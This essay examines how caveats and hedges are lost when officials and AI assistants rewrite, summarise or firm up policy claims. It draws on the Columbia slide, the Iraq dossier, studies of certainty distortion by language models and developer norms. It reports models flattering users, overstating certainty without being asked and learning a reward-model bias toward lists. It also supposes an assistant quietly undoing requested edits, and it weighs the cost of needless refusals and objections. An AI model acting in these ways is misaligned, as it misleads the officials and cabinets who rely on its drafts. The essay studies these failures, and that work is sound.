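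A drafting model can apply the same check whenever only one of several outcomes can happen, such as stocks lasting, running out in the first week or running out in the second. The check doesn't work on the ministry's ten consequences, because several can happen at once and their probabilities may add up to far more than 100%. The model therefore can't tell from the total whether the list has inflated them.

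### The Columbia slide

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia during its launch. While the crew was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage and presented their results to NASA managers on slides. Columbia broke up on its return, and all seven astronauts died. The accident investigation board devoted a page of its report to one of those slides and included an analysis by Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information.

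The slide used six levels of headings and bullets for 11 simple sentences. According to the title shown to managers, a review of test data indicated "conservatism", which referred to the choice of models for predicting damage. The engineers put the most important fact at the bottom, which was that the foam had a volume of about 1,920 cubic inches and the pieces in the tests only 3, a 640-fold difference (later analysis put it at 400). The slide also used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings that ranged from a detectable effect to damage that would kill everyone aboard.

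The ministry's bullets all have equal standing, but the engineers used indents to rank the ones on this slide, and they ranked them wrongly. In a paragraph, they would have had to connect the two main points, perhaps like this: "The model overestimated damage in the tests, but this foam was 640 times larger than the test pieces, so we cannot tell from the tests whether the shuttle is safe." The bullets left out the "but" and "so" that make this a warning.

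The board thought it easy to understand how a senior manager could read the slide and miss that lives were at stake. It also criticised NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers. But it found many other failures. Managers had leaned towards the view that the foam was harmless, turned down requests for pictures of the damage, and given the engineers' analysis three minutes in their meeting, so a good paragraph in place of the slide might not have changed their minds.

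### Why models write lists

Models sometimes write lists that users didn't ask for, and a 2024 study shows one way they can learn to do this.

Developers often train assistants with a *reward model*, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The assistant then learns to write answers that score well. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested 200 pairs of answers that were identical except that one had its list formatting removed. A judge indifferent to format would prefer the list about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred it 76% of the time. Of six open preference models, two preferred it about half the time and the other four between 69% and 94% of the time.

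Very little data created the preference for lists. A reward model trained on data without lists chose them 51% of the time. When examples favouring lists made up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The researchers then trained assistants with several reward models, and the assistants wrote even more lists than before. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model can add a list more easily than it can improve the answer's content.

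People may like lists too. In about 50,000 comparisons by chatbot users, the answers they preferred contained more lists than the ones they rejected. The preferred answers were also longer (an average of 192 words, against 160 for the rejected ones), so the lists may not have been why users chose them.

The reward model's preference for lists was harder to remove than to create. Deleting every training pair with a list or bold text removed 57% of the data and made the model worse at judging answers. Training it to score format separately worked better, reducing its preference for lists from 92.5% to about 54% with little or no loss in quality.

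The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages don't show how strongly current assistants favour lists. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test whether readers believe a claim more when it is bulleted. But a model that has learned that lists score well may turn a reasoned paragraph into bullets and drop each "because" that linked its claims. Officials can counter this by instructing the assistant to write consequences as connected prose unless they are independent of each other.

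### The ministry's list, rewritten

To repair the list, the assistant first looks for each item's basis in the storage statistics, the review of the five-day interruption, and the weather and demand records the official added later.

| Item in the first list | Basis | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks fall sharply | Follows from the loss of imports | Main list, as the chance that stocks run out |
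| Industry faces rationing | The review of the earlier interruption | Main list |
| Fertiliser plants shut down | Follows if they lose their gas | Main list, tied to the cuts |
| Plants close permanently; food prices rise | None | Speculation |
| Neighbours restrict electricity exports | Contradicts an assumption of the paper | Stated with the assumptions |
| Gas and electricity prices, lay-offs, public trust | None | Named as left out |

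The new version has three main items:

> We assume that gas imports stop for the first two weeks of January, that 17.5 days' worth of gas is in storage on January 1, and that neighbouring countries keep exporting electricity. The best-supported consequences come first, whether or not they are the most likely. There is about a 15% chance (range 7–29%) that gas stocks would run out before imports resumed, since early January was cold enough to cause this in 6 of the last 40 years, according to the weather and demand records. With only 14 days' worth in storage, the chance would be about even. The network operator would likely (55–80%) cut gas to industry while still supplying households. It did so in the five-day interruption, according to the ministry's review, but that is a single case, so our confidence is low. Fertiliser plants, which use gas as their raw material, are no more likely to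 stop producing than those cuts are to happen, because they would stop only if the cuts reached them. We speculate that some of these plants may never reopen and that food prices could then rise, but we have no evidence on either point and give no probability. We left out gas and electricity prices, lay-offs and public trust because none of our documents covers them, though any of them could matter more than the consequences above.

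Ordering by basis puts the least likely item first. This suits a cabinet deciding what to act on, though it would be odd in a list of "most likely" consequences. Item 1 is supported by forty years of records, and ministers can still reduce the risk. If the list were ordered by likelihood, the cuts to industry would come first because of one past event.

The range in item 2 needs a reason, since one case can't establish a frequency. An old rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that something happens next time as

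(times it happened + 1) / (number of cases + 2)

With one case out of one, the rule gives 2/3, or 67%, which falls within "likely". The rule assumes that nothing else is known. If the official can find the operator's current rules for emergencies, the draft should use those instead.

Item 3 refers to item 2 because a reader might otherwise count them as separate pieces of bad news. The speculation has its own paragraph so that readers don't mistake it for item 4.

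If the cabinet has room for only a few lines, the assistant can cut item 3 and shorten the reasons. It should keep the line about what it left out, because the students and mechanics were poor at noticing missing branches.

### When a list is the right form

A list works well when its items are separate and have the same standing. The ministry could reasonably list the documents it used, the steps for declaring an emergency or the officials to call, and readers would not mistake these for predictions. When a list really is complete, such as one naming every gas storage site in the country, the impression of completeness is correct.

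Lists are good for collecting guesses, too. An official who wants to know what the ministry may have overlooked should ask for twenty possible consequences, and the assistant should supply them under a heading such as "Ideas to check, with no evidence yet". If somebody later moves the items into a cabinet paper without the heading, readers may mistake the guesses for findings.

A paragraph is usually better than a list when claims depend on each other, because it has room for "because", "unless" and "only if". A table works well when readers need to compare several claims on the same points, such as likelihood and source. An empty cell in the source column is easier to spot than a missing phrase in a bullet.

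A request for a fixed number can mean different things. "Ten" may be the number of rows on a form, a limit on length or just a round number, and most officials would probably accept fewer if they knew why. The assistant should therefore treat the number as a maximum when the items are supposed to have evidence behind them, and explain the shortfall in its reply:

> The documents support three consequences, so I have listed three. I can suggest seven more, but they would be guesses, so I would keep them in a separate list. Price data from the last interruption might support one or two of them.

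This tells the official how to get closer to ten. If the form does have ten rows, the assistant can fill the other seven with guesses and mark each one "speculation, no source".

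## Do hedges survive rewriting and summarising?

Few people will read the energy ministry's paper in its original form. An official will cut it to a page for the minister, and the press office may take two sentences from that page for a statement. An AI assistant can do both jobs in seconds, but each time it might turn "about a 15% chance that gas stocks run out" into "gas stocks will run out". Institutions were losing hedges this way long before they had language models.

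### The Iraq dossier

In September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons to argue for stronger action against the country. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004), the dossier relied mainly on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which advises ministers on intelligence. After the 2003 invasion, troops found no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons, and a committee led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reviewed the intelligence.

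Butler's committee compared the dossier with three earlier JIC assessments. The JIC had warned ministers that its intelligence was limited, especially on chemical and biological weapons. Officials lost some of these warnings when they turned the assessments into the dossier, as Butler explained in a statement reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004). Readers may therefore have thought the intelligence was "fuller and firmer" than it was. Publishing the dossier in the JIC's name added to the problem, because readers then relied on the intelligence more than it justified.

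The committee found no evidence of deliberate distortion, and the first readers thought the dossier cautious, even dull. So a text can lose its caveats unintentionally and still not sound alarmist.

Some of the dossier's faults were already in the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments. The committee had included an unclear report that Iraq could deploy chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes, and the dossier repeated it. Copying the committee's wording exactly would have kept that fault.

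Since Butler's report, the front page of every JIC assessment has included a box on the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence alongside the main judgements. Sir John Scarlett, who chaired the JIC in 2002, described the change to the official inquiry into the war, whose report covers it in *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*.

### From press release to newspaper

The best evidence on how often people lose hedges comes from health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) covers 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities, the research papers behind them and 668 news stories. Many of the papers had found only a correlation. For these, the researchers rated each text's main claim on a seven-point scale that places "might increase cancer risk" below "can increase", and "can increase"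 below "increases".

A third of the press releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper they described. When a press release exaggerated the causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. For animal studies, 86% of news stories presented the results as findings about people when the press release did, compared with 10% when it didn't.

Journalists probably copied much of the exaggeration from press releases, but an observational study can't establish that, because press officers and journalists may each be inclined to exaggerate the same findings. Caveats were rare in press releases, but as with exaggerations, news stories were more likely to have one if the press release did.

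Sumner and colleagues found no sign that caveats put journalists off, a worry that may lead press officers to leave them out. Of the press releases with a caveat on a causal claim, 69% led to at least one news story, compared with 51% of those without. However, few releases had caveats, and the difference could be due to chance.

Press officers may also have learned from the study. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of press releases overstating a causal claim fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the study came out. The drop could have other causes, and overstatement in news stories did not fall significantly.

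### Measuring certainty distortion

Language models now do much of this rewriting. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured what happens to certainty when they do. *Certainty distortion* is a change in how certain a text sounds after a rewrite that should have kept its meaning. If c is the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

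and the distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which δ isn't zero. Turning "stocks may run low" into "stocks will run low" makes δ positive.

Nobody can reliably judge c from a sentence, so the researchers estimated δ by comparing the two texts. They gave both to GPT-5.4 mini as "Text A" and "Text B", without revealing which was the original. The model chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". It then judged the pair again in reverse order, because models tend to favour one position. If the two verdicts picked different texts, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

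To check this judge, the researchers had 129 people rate 240 of the pairs in the same way. They agreed with each other only weakly (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical person. So the model tracks the average human rating better than a typical person does, but it still makes many errors on single pairs. Random errors could make the distortion rates too high, but they wouldn't explain why increases in certainty outnumber decreases.

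### How often models change the certainty

The researchers used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge or similar marker. Five models paraphrased each sentence and also rewrote the scientific ones in the style of *The New York Times* and the medical ones in plain language for patients. The table gives the distortion rates.

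| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38% | 44% | 26% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 75% | 29% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60% | 75% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43% | 58% | 31% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 69% | 38% | 26% |

Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. But on scientific text, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often, and on medical text, Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

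News-style rewrites caused the most distortion in the study, so a press office that asks an assistant to make a paragraph "read like a news story" is requesting the riskiest kind. Claude and Gemini adopted phrases such as "scientists have discovered", which present a result as established. Human journalists do this too, but the same judge found distortion in only 24% of real news versions of the findings. That comparison is rough because the journalists may have had more context than the models.

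The researchers also had each model paraphrase its own output, five times in all. With scientific sentences, nearly all the distortion came in the first round. With medical ones it kept growing, and the share that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. If every round had raised certainty in a fifth of the remaining sentences, the total would have been

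1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

or 67%. So the damage slowed down, and the first rewrite did as much as the next four together.

Larger models were not consistently better. On news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 distorted 56% of sentences and Haiku 75%, but GPT-5.4 distorted 46% and its nano version 44%. GPT-5.4 also lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it, so an office can't assume that its assistant will always overstate certainty. A model that adds "may" to a figure from the storage statistics has also distorted it.

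### Whole documents

Officials usually summarise whole papers, and a model doing this can merge or drop claims. Belem and colleagues extended their test to 500 abstracts of academic papers and 800 radiology reports, matching each claim in the source to its counterpart in the output. Models changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims from abstracts, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. They changed only 2–5% of the claims from radiology reports. The researchers have not yet checked this version of the judge against human judgments.

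A second study of clinical text found far more distortion. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) marked 9,184 phrases such as "possible pneumonia" with one of five levels of certainty, across 1,200 documents that included radiology reports and discharge summaries. Three models summarised the documents for other clinicians and rewrote them for patients. When a condition still appeared in the output, it kept its original level of certainty only 34–46% of the time, and in about 40% of cases the model now stated it as definite.

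Belem and colleagues averaged over all the sentences they could match, hedged or not, while Du and colleagues looked only at phrases that carried a marker of certainty. About a third of those phrases were firm denials such as "no evidence of", so the figures from Du and colleagues don't describe hedges alone. Their phrases were also extracted by a program, and reviewers found only 82% of a sample correct. How often hedges are lost in whole documents remains unclear, but a low average over all sentences can hide heavy losses among the few that matter most.

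Du and colleagues also asked one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to name the level of certainty in single phrases, and it was right 78% of the time. The model could usually recognise a hedge when asked, but it still failed to keep hedges when summarising.

Law may have the same problem. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) cites *Epistemic erosion* (Nnamdi and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that models shift certainty in legal, clinical and scientific text. Nnamdi and colleagues class this as a separate error from hallucination, in which a model invents facts.

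### Stronger claims without a missing hedge

A summary can also strengthen a claim that had no hedge. The ministry's review reports that the network operator "cut supplies to industry before households" in one interruption. If a summary changes this to "the operator cuts supplies to industry before households", the change of tense turns a single event into a general rule.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for overgeneralised conclusions in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as overgeneralised if the summary changed the past tense to the present, dropped a quantity ("many patients" becoming "patients"), or turned a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions, while Claude models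 did so least.

The researchers also compared models' summaries of medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles, so shortening an article does not have to broaden its conclusions.

A broad conclusion in the present tense is fine if the operator's rules require cuts to industry first. But the model has to find that rule in a source, and a summary of the review doesn't justify the change.

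### Instructions and settings

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what to preserve. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts for scientific text: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and leave the certainty unchanged. Together these cut distortion from 51% to 40% in paraphrases and from 64% to 42% in news rewrites. Only the third made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. That removes the bias on average, but a minister may still read a claim that the model got wrong.

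In the clinical study, an instruction to preserve hedges raised the share of phrases with the right certainty by 7 to 19 percentage points. The highest share was 63%.

A general request for accuracy can make a summary's conclusions broader. Peters and Chin-Yee had ChatGPT-4o summarise medical abstracts, about 20% of which had broad conclusions. With a simple request, 65% of the summaries had broad conclusions, compared with 80% when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies. The instruction should therefore name what to preserve, as in "keep every probability, condition and statement about missing evidence".

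Evidence conflicts on whether lowering a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, helps preserve hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at a temperature of zero than at 0.7, but Belem and colleagues found 9–20% more certainty distortion at zero than at their normal setting. The two studies tested different models and measured different things, so an office shouldn't rely on temperature to protect its hedges.

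### Writing hedges that are hard to lose

Because many errors remain even with instructions, the drafter should also write claims that are hard to distort when rewritten or summarised. The following advice is inferred from the evidence, and none of these studies tested it on official papers.

The hedge should be in the same clause as the claim. If the ministry writes, "Some fertiliser plants would close permanently. This is speculative, because neither document covers it," someone who copies only the first sentence presents speculation as a finding. "We speculate, without evidence, that some fertiliser plants would close permanently" is safer. This wording protects against cutting and copying more than against rewording, since the models in the certainty study changed hedges that were already in the same sentence as the claim.

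The summary should repeat the hedge. The JIC's front-page box applies this idea, although no one has published a test of whether it works. The drafter should write the summary together with the paper, because a later summariser may not know which caveats matter. In the ministry's paper, the low confidence in the 15% estimate is the caveat most at risk, because it is in a separate sentence that a summariser can easily drop.

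The drafter can get around this by putting the reason for the low confidence, which is the uncertain storage level, into the claim itself:

> If gas imports stop for the first two weeks of January, the chance of running out is about 15% with 17.5 days' worth in storage and about 50% with 14.

This sentence stays accurate when someone quotes it alone, unlike "There is a 15% chance of running out of gas", which omits both the interruption and the assumption about storage. In the press-release study, news stories exaggerated much less when the press release hadn't, which gives some reason to think that a ready-made sentence helps. A press office that has a good short version also has less reason to ask a model for one.

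### Comparing the final text with the source

Some hedges will still disappear, so somebody has to compare the finished text with the source claim by claim. Suppose an assistant shortens the ministry's paper to this:

> Gas stocks could run out in a two-week interruption. The operator cuts industry before households. Fertiliser plants would stop, and some may close permanently, raising food prices.

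| The paper | The summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| About a 15% chance that stocks run out, with 17.5 days' worth in storage on January 1 | Stocks "could run out" | The probability and the assumption are gone. |
| The operator would likely (55–80%) cut industry first, as it did in one earlier interruption. | The operator "cuts industry before households" | One past case has become a rule. |
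| Plants would stop only if the cuts reached them. | Plants "would stop" | The condition is gone. |
| Speculation that some plants may never reopen and that food prices could then rise | Some "may close permanently, raising food prices" | "May" is still there, but the reader no longer learns that there is no evidence. |

A check for hedges alone might pass the last row. The studies measured how certain or how broad a claim sounded, but did not test whether readers could still tell an inference from a speculation. This gap matters for official papers because a summary can keep every "may" and still lose the claim status.

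Officials should check each new version against the original wording. "Some plants may never reopen" can become "plants are at risk of permanent closure", then "plants face permanent closure", then "plants will close". An official who compares each version only with the one before might accept every step. For the same reason, a model asked for a shorter version should start from the full paper, not an earlier summary.

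Models can help with the comparison, but Kaliutau found that they often approve a changed qualifier when the surrounding text has also changed, and that a short checklist reduces these mistakes. Kaliutau also suggests keeping the original words next to the edited sentence so that a reviewer can see at once what changed. In a long paper, officials can limit this to the claims the decision depends on.

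Whoever does the checking needs to see the sources. Before the Iraq dossier came out, the intelligence expert Brian Jones and his staff raised concerns about it. Their superiors overruled them because of a report the experts had not seen. Butler's committee concluded that the concerns were justified and that the experts should have seen the report.

The source also has to be the evidence itself, not a model's first answer about it. The report on the Chinese ship could have matched the chatbot's answer perfectly, so the analyst needed to compare the report with the manifest data.

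## What should a model do when an official asks for firmer wording?

An assistant can drop a hedge by accident or because an official asks it to. The official who ordered the energy ministry's paper might find it too cautious and reply "remove the caveats", "make it one page", "give me ten" or "format this as an official assessment". These are ordinary requests from people whose ministers have little time, and following them would improve many papers. But the assistant can carry out each one with or without making the claims stronger.

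| Request | Leaves the claims as strong as before | Makes them stronger |
|---|---|---|
| "Remove the caveats" | Delete "may" from a figure that comes straight from the storage statistics. | Delete the assumption that 17.5 days' worth of gas is in storage on January 1. |
| "Make it one page" | Cut background and the least useful claims. | Keep every claim and cut the conditions. |
| "Give me ten" | Add seven guesses under their own heading. | Number the guesses along with the three supported consequences. |
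| "Format this as an official assessment" | Use the ministry's template. | Add "we assess with high confidence" when nobody has assessed anything. |

A model can check whether firmer wording makes a new claim by looking for an event that would make the new sentence false but not the old one. For example, changing "some fertiliser plants may never reopen" to "some fertiliser plants will never reopen" makes a new claim, because only the second sentence would be false if every plant reopened in March.

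This check misses changes to a claim's basis. If the assistant cuts "we speculate, without evidence, that" from the front of a sentence, the same events would still prove the claim right or wrong, but the reader no longer learns that it is a guess. The assistant also has to check whether the edit changes how a reader would answer "how do they know?" Putting the same words into a template can change that answer too, as may have happened with the report on the Chinese ship.

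### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave and which it also uses to train them. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should be calibrated, so that it "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". They want this even when Claude's view conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body, so a ministry's position alone is not a reason for Claude to sound more certain. They also treat deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate someone, as a breach of honesty, and putting "may" in every sentence to be safe could be such a breach.

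These rules cover only Claude's *sincere assertions*, meaning first-person claims that something is true. A *performative assertion* is one that both speakers know does not directly express the speaker's own views, such as a line in a persuasive essay the user requested. Claude is not lying when it writes the essay, though it might add a caveat.

Askell and Carlsmith treat whether Claude should help with a text that could mislead other people as a question about harm. They don't want Claude to produce deceptive essays or summaries, and they ask it to weigh how likely and how severe the harm would be, how many people it would affect and how directly Claude would cause it. The document applies to Anthropic's general-access models, but some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it, so a ministry using one can't assume that all of this holds.

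OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values on October 29, 2026, according to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One value is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is care, which includes following relevant professional norms. For a model drafting intelligence reports, those norms would presumably include the rule that analysts separate information from judgement.

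Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. The old version (OpenAI, October 2025) has a detailed section on uncertainty, though OpenAI may have changed some of the details since. Its rule of thumb was that a model should express uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and more explicitly when the model is less sure or an error would be more serious. By default, the model was to use everyday language and give percentages only if asked, so an official who wants wording like "about a 15% chance (range 7–29%)" should ask for a percentage.

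One example in the 2025 text comes close to marking the status of each claim. A user asks why one company wants to buy another. In the answer OpenAI approved, the model gives the reasons reported in the press, adds one the company "might also" have, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rejected an answer that used "because" to state the reason as fact, as well as one that said it was all just speculation.

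The 2025 text also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. On this ranking, removing a needless hedge improves a paper. But a ranking doesn't settle how sure a model should be before it writes flatly. Suppose that the outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −c points, and that a claim has probability p of being true. Flat wording has the higher expected score when

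2p − c(1 − p) > p − (1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/c. If c is 2, the model should write flatly about anything more likely than not. If c is 10, it should do so only above 90%. A cabinet paper needs a high c, because other people will act on it and may never see the conversation in which the model could have explained its doubts.

### Whose claim is it?

The official who asks for firmer wording has a good case. The ministry issues the paper, can change any word of it and answers for the result. The official may also know things that the assistant doesn't, perhaps from a call to the plants' owners or from a secret report that can't be shared with a chatbot. And sometimes an official is entitled to a draft that argues for one side. If the energy ministry is asking the finance ministry to pay for a gas reserve, for example, the finance ministry expects it to make the strongest case for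 one.

Models also place their own hedges poorly, so a model that overruled an expert would often be wrong. In a passage of the 2026 Model Spec quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement.

The opposing argument starts from the definition of a performative assertion, which requires both speakers to know that the statement is not the speaker's own view. The official and the assistant may both know that a line is a guess, but the cabinet members who receive the paper were not in the conversation, and they take it as the ministry's finding because it carries the ministry's name. The finance ministry can recognise a bid for money as a bid, but a paper on the consequences of a gas interruption gives its readers no reason to expect advocacy.

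If the assistant filled a gap in the documents with something from its training, the official could easily assume that the sentence came from the ministry's review. The caveat is the only sign that it didn't, so an official who asks for "no caveats" may be asking the assistant to delete a warning they haven't understood.

The answer depends mostly on who knows which lines are guesses. A sentence in the draft need not be the assistant's own assertion, but anything the assistant tells the official about the draft is. If it says "I have shortened this without changing the meaning" when a guess has become a finding, it is sincerely asserting something false. Honesty therefore requires the assistant at least to make sure the official knows which lines are guesses.

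The assistant's duty to the cabinet is better understood as a duty to avoid harm. Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. This duty grows with the stakes. An overstatement about fertiliser plants might waste some money, while the overstatement about the ship's cargo put armed personnel on standby to board the ship.

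OpenAI took a different approach in 2025, with a default rule against misleading either the user or third parties, which would include the cabinet. Users could override the rule only with an explicit instruction. "Remove the caveats" does not explicitly tell the model to mislead the cabinet, so a model following OpenAI's rule should not have treated it as permission to do so.

The ministry owns the paper, and an official drafting it an hour before the deadline may not have the authority to lower its standards. Newsroom America reports that under the 2026 Model Spec, developers direct an application within limits set by OpenAI, and users direct the work within limits set by the developers. A ministry that builds its own assistant on an OpenAI model is the developer. It can require every cabinet draft to show the status of each claim, which settles the question before officials are under deadline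 pressure.

### Do models give in?

Developers' published norms describe how they intend their models to behave, but models don't always follow them. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its norms. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too flattering and agreeable.

In rewriting experiments by Belem and colleagues, most models tended to raise the certainty of claims without being asked to. This evidence is indirect, because no user in those tests objected to a caveat and asked again. A model that strengthens claims unprompted seems unlikely to keep a caveat when a minister's office insists on removing it, but this is an inference, and current models could give way often or rarely.

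A model should change its wording when an official adds evidence, such as "the plants' owners told us this last week", but not when the official just says "be bolder" for the third time. The 2025 Model Spec similarly says that, on factual questions, the model should not change its position solely to agree with the user.

### Four responses to one request

The ministry's paper contains this sentence about fertiliser plants:

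> We speculate that some of these plants may never reopen and that food prices could then rise, but we have no evidence on either point and give no probability.

Suppose the official replies, "Too weak. Make it firmer." The assistant should first try to tighten the prose and keep the strength of the claim:

> We speculate, without evidence, that plant closures could become permanent and raise food prices.

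This version has 14 words instead of 29 and is just as honest. People who call a sentence weak often mean that it is long, so the official may accept the shorter one.

If the official wants a stronger claim, the assistant can ask for the missing basis: "Do we have anything from the plants' owners on whether they would restart?" Suppose the official answers that two producers told the ministry they could not afford to restart after a stop of more than ten days. The assistant can then write:

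> Two fertiliser producers have told the ministry that they could not afford to restart their plants after a stop of more than ten days. Two weeks of cuts would therefore probably close those plants for good, though the producers want to avoid cuts and so have a reason to exaggerate.

The speculation is now an inference, so the official can have the firmer sentence. The claim about food prices still has no basis, so it stays a speculation or comes out. The assistant can't verify what the producers said, but it can normally take the official's word and name the source in the text, where a colleague can check it. If the official has no document but has twenty years in the industry, the assistant can honestly write "in the judgement of the ministry's gas team", provided the team holds that view.

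Sometimes the official has no further basis and simply wants a clean page. The assistant can then deliver the text with a separate note that lists its speculative claims. The paper would contain only the first of these passages:

> Some of these plants may never reopen, and food prices could then rise.

> Note for whoever clears this paper: the lines on permanent closures and food prices are guesses. None of our documents covers either point.

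The official now has the same information as the assistant and can decide what the cabinet needs. But the note can get lost, especially if it is in a chat window rather than in the file. This response suits a paper that a colleague will still review. If the draft goes straight to ministers, the words "without evidence" should stay in the sentence.

That leaves the official who has read the note and still asks for "The ministry assesses that some fertiliser plants will close permanently, which will raise food prices." Here the assistant should decline, but only to write that sentence. It can finish everything else and reply:

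> I have made the other changes. I have not written that plants will close permanently, because we have nothing that supports it and the cabinet would read it as a finding. I can write that plants might close permanently, attribute the prediction to whoever made it, or leave the point out.

The model should openly refuse to make the wording firmer. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to make clear when it isn't fully helping, instead of passing off a weaker version as its best work. An assistant that promised firmer wording and then quietly put "might" back in would be deceiving the official to protect the cabinet.

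A model's refusal can still help, even though the official can change "might" to "will" in seconds. A person then has to make the change knowingly, and the ministry can ask that person about it later. Refusing won't stop an official who is determined to mislead the cabinet, but it would do more good with one who was merely in a hurry.

If the official wants an advocate's draft, the assistant can argue forcefully under a heading such as "The case for a gas reserve", because readers will know that the draft argues one side. It can open with the danger of permanent closures and leave the counterarguments to the finance ministry, but it still shouldn't invent findings.

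### What unnecessary resistance costs

Most requests for firmer wording are probably harmless, so an assistant that treats them all with suspicion will mostly be wrong. Suppose that 90 of every 100 requests concern only style and the other ten would overstate a claim. If the assistant objects to 18 of the 90 and eight of the ten, about 70% of its 26 objections are needless. Officials who notice this will soon stop reading the objections, including the eight valid ones.

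An official who can't get a usable page from one assistant can paste the paper into another that never objects, or write it from memory without checking the sources. Askell and Carlsmith list needless caveats, lectures and watered-down help among the faults they want Claude to avoid, and they don't regard an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. A cabinet that gets a clear paper a day late, or a vague one on time, may make a worse decision about gas.

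The simplest way for the assistant to object is to name the claim and offer a replacement in one sentence, and to do so only once. In 2025 OpenAI wanted models to raise a concern briefly, then respect the user's decision once the user understood the concern. The assistant should do the same for nearly everything in the ministry's paper, including its length, its order and which risks it leads with.

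## How can training teach a model to mark speculation?

An assistant can tell the energy ministry which lines are guesses only if it keeps track of them as it writes. Instructions help a little. When researchers told models to preserve hedges, the models kept more of them but still dropped many. A developer can go further by changing the model's habits through training, though most training so far has probably encouraged models to sound sure.

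### Why guessing pays

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant, partly through reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual scoring rewards guessing.

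Most tests of language models mark an answer right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". Suppose that a model has a guess with a 30% chance of being right. On average, the guess earns

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing wins whenever the chance is above zero, as it does for a student in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. If two models know exactly the same things and only one admits its doubts, the other gets the higher score.

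Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score it lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts. Developers choose data and methods partly by these scores, so a test can shape a model without being part of its training.

The remedy is to charge for errors. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the same guess averages

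0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

and the model does better to admit that it doesn't know. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t, so a penalty of 3 sets the bar at 75%. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to the stakes.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on 4,326 factual questions, with and without a stated penalty for errors. Each model was also tested with a simple safeguard: answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, fell from 71% correct to 61%. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the safeguard raised every score. With stated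 penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

The argument fits short questions best. A drafter can also hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask the official for a source, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a choice between answering and saying "I don't know" omits these options. They show that the grading rewards overconfidence, but they don't measure how much of models' overconfidence it causes.

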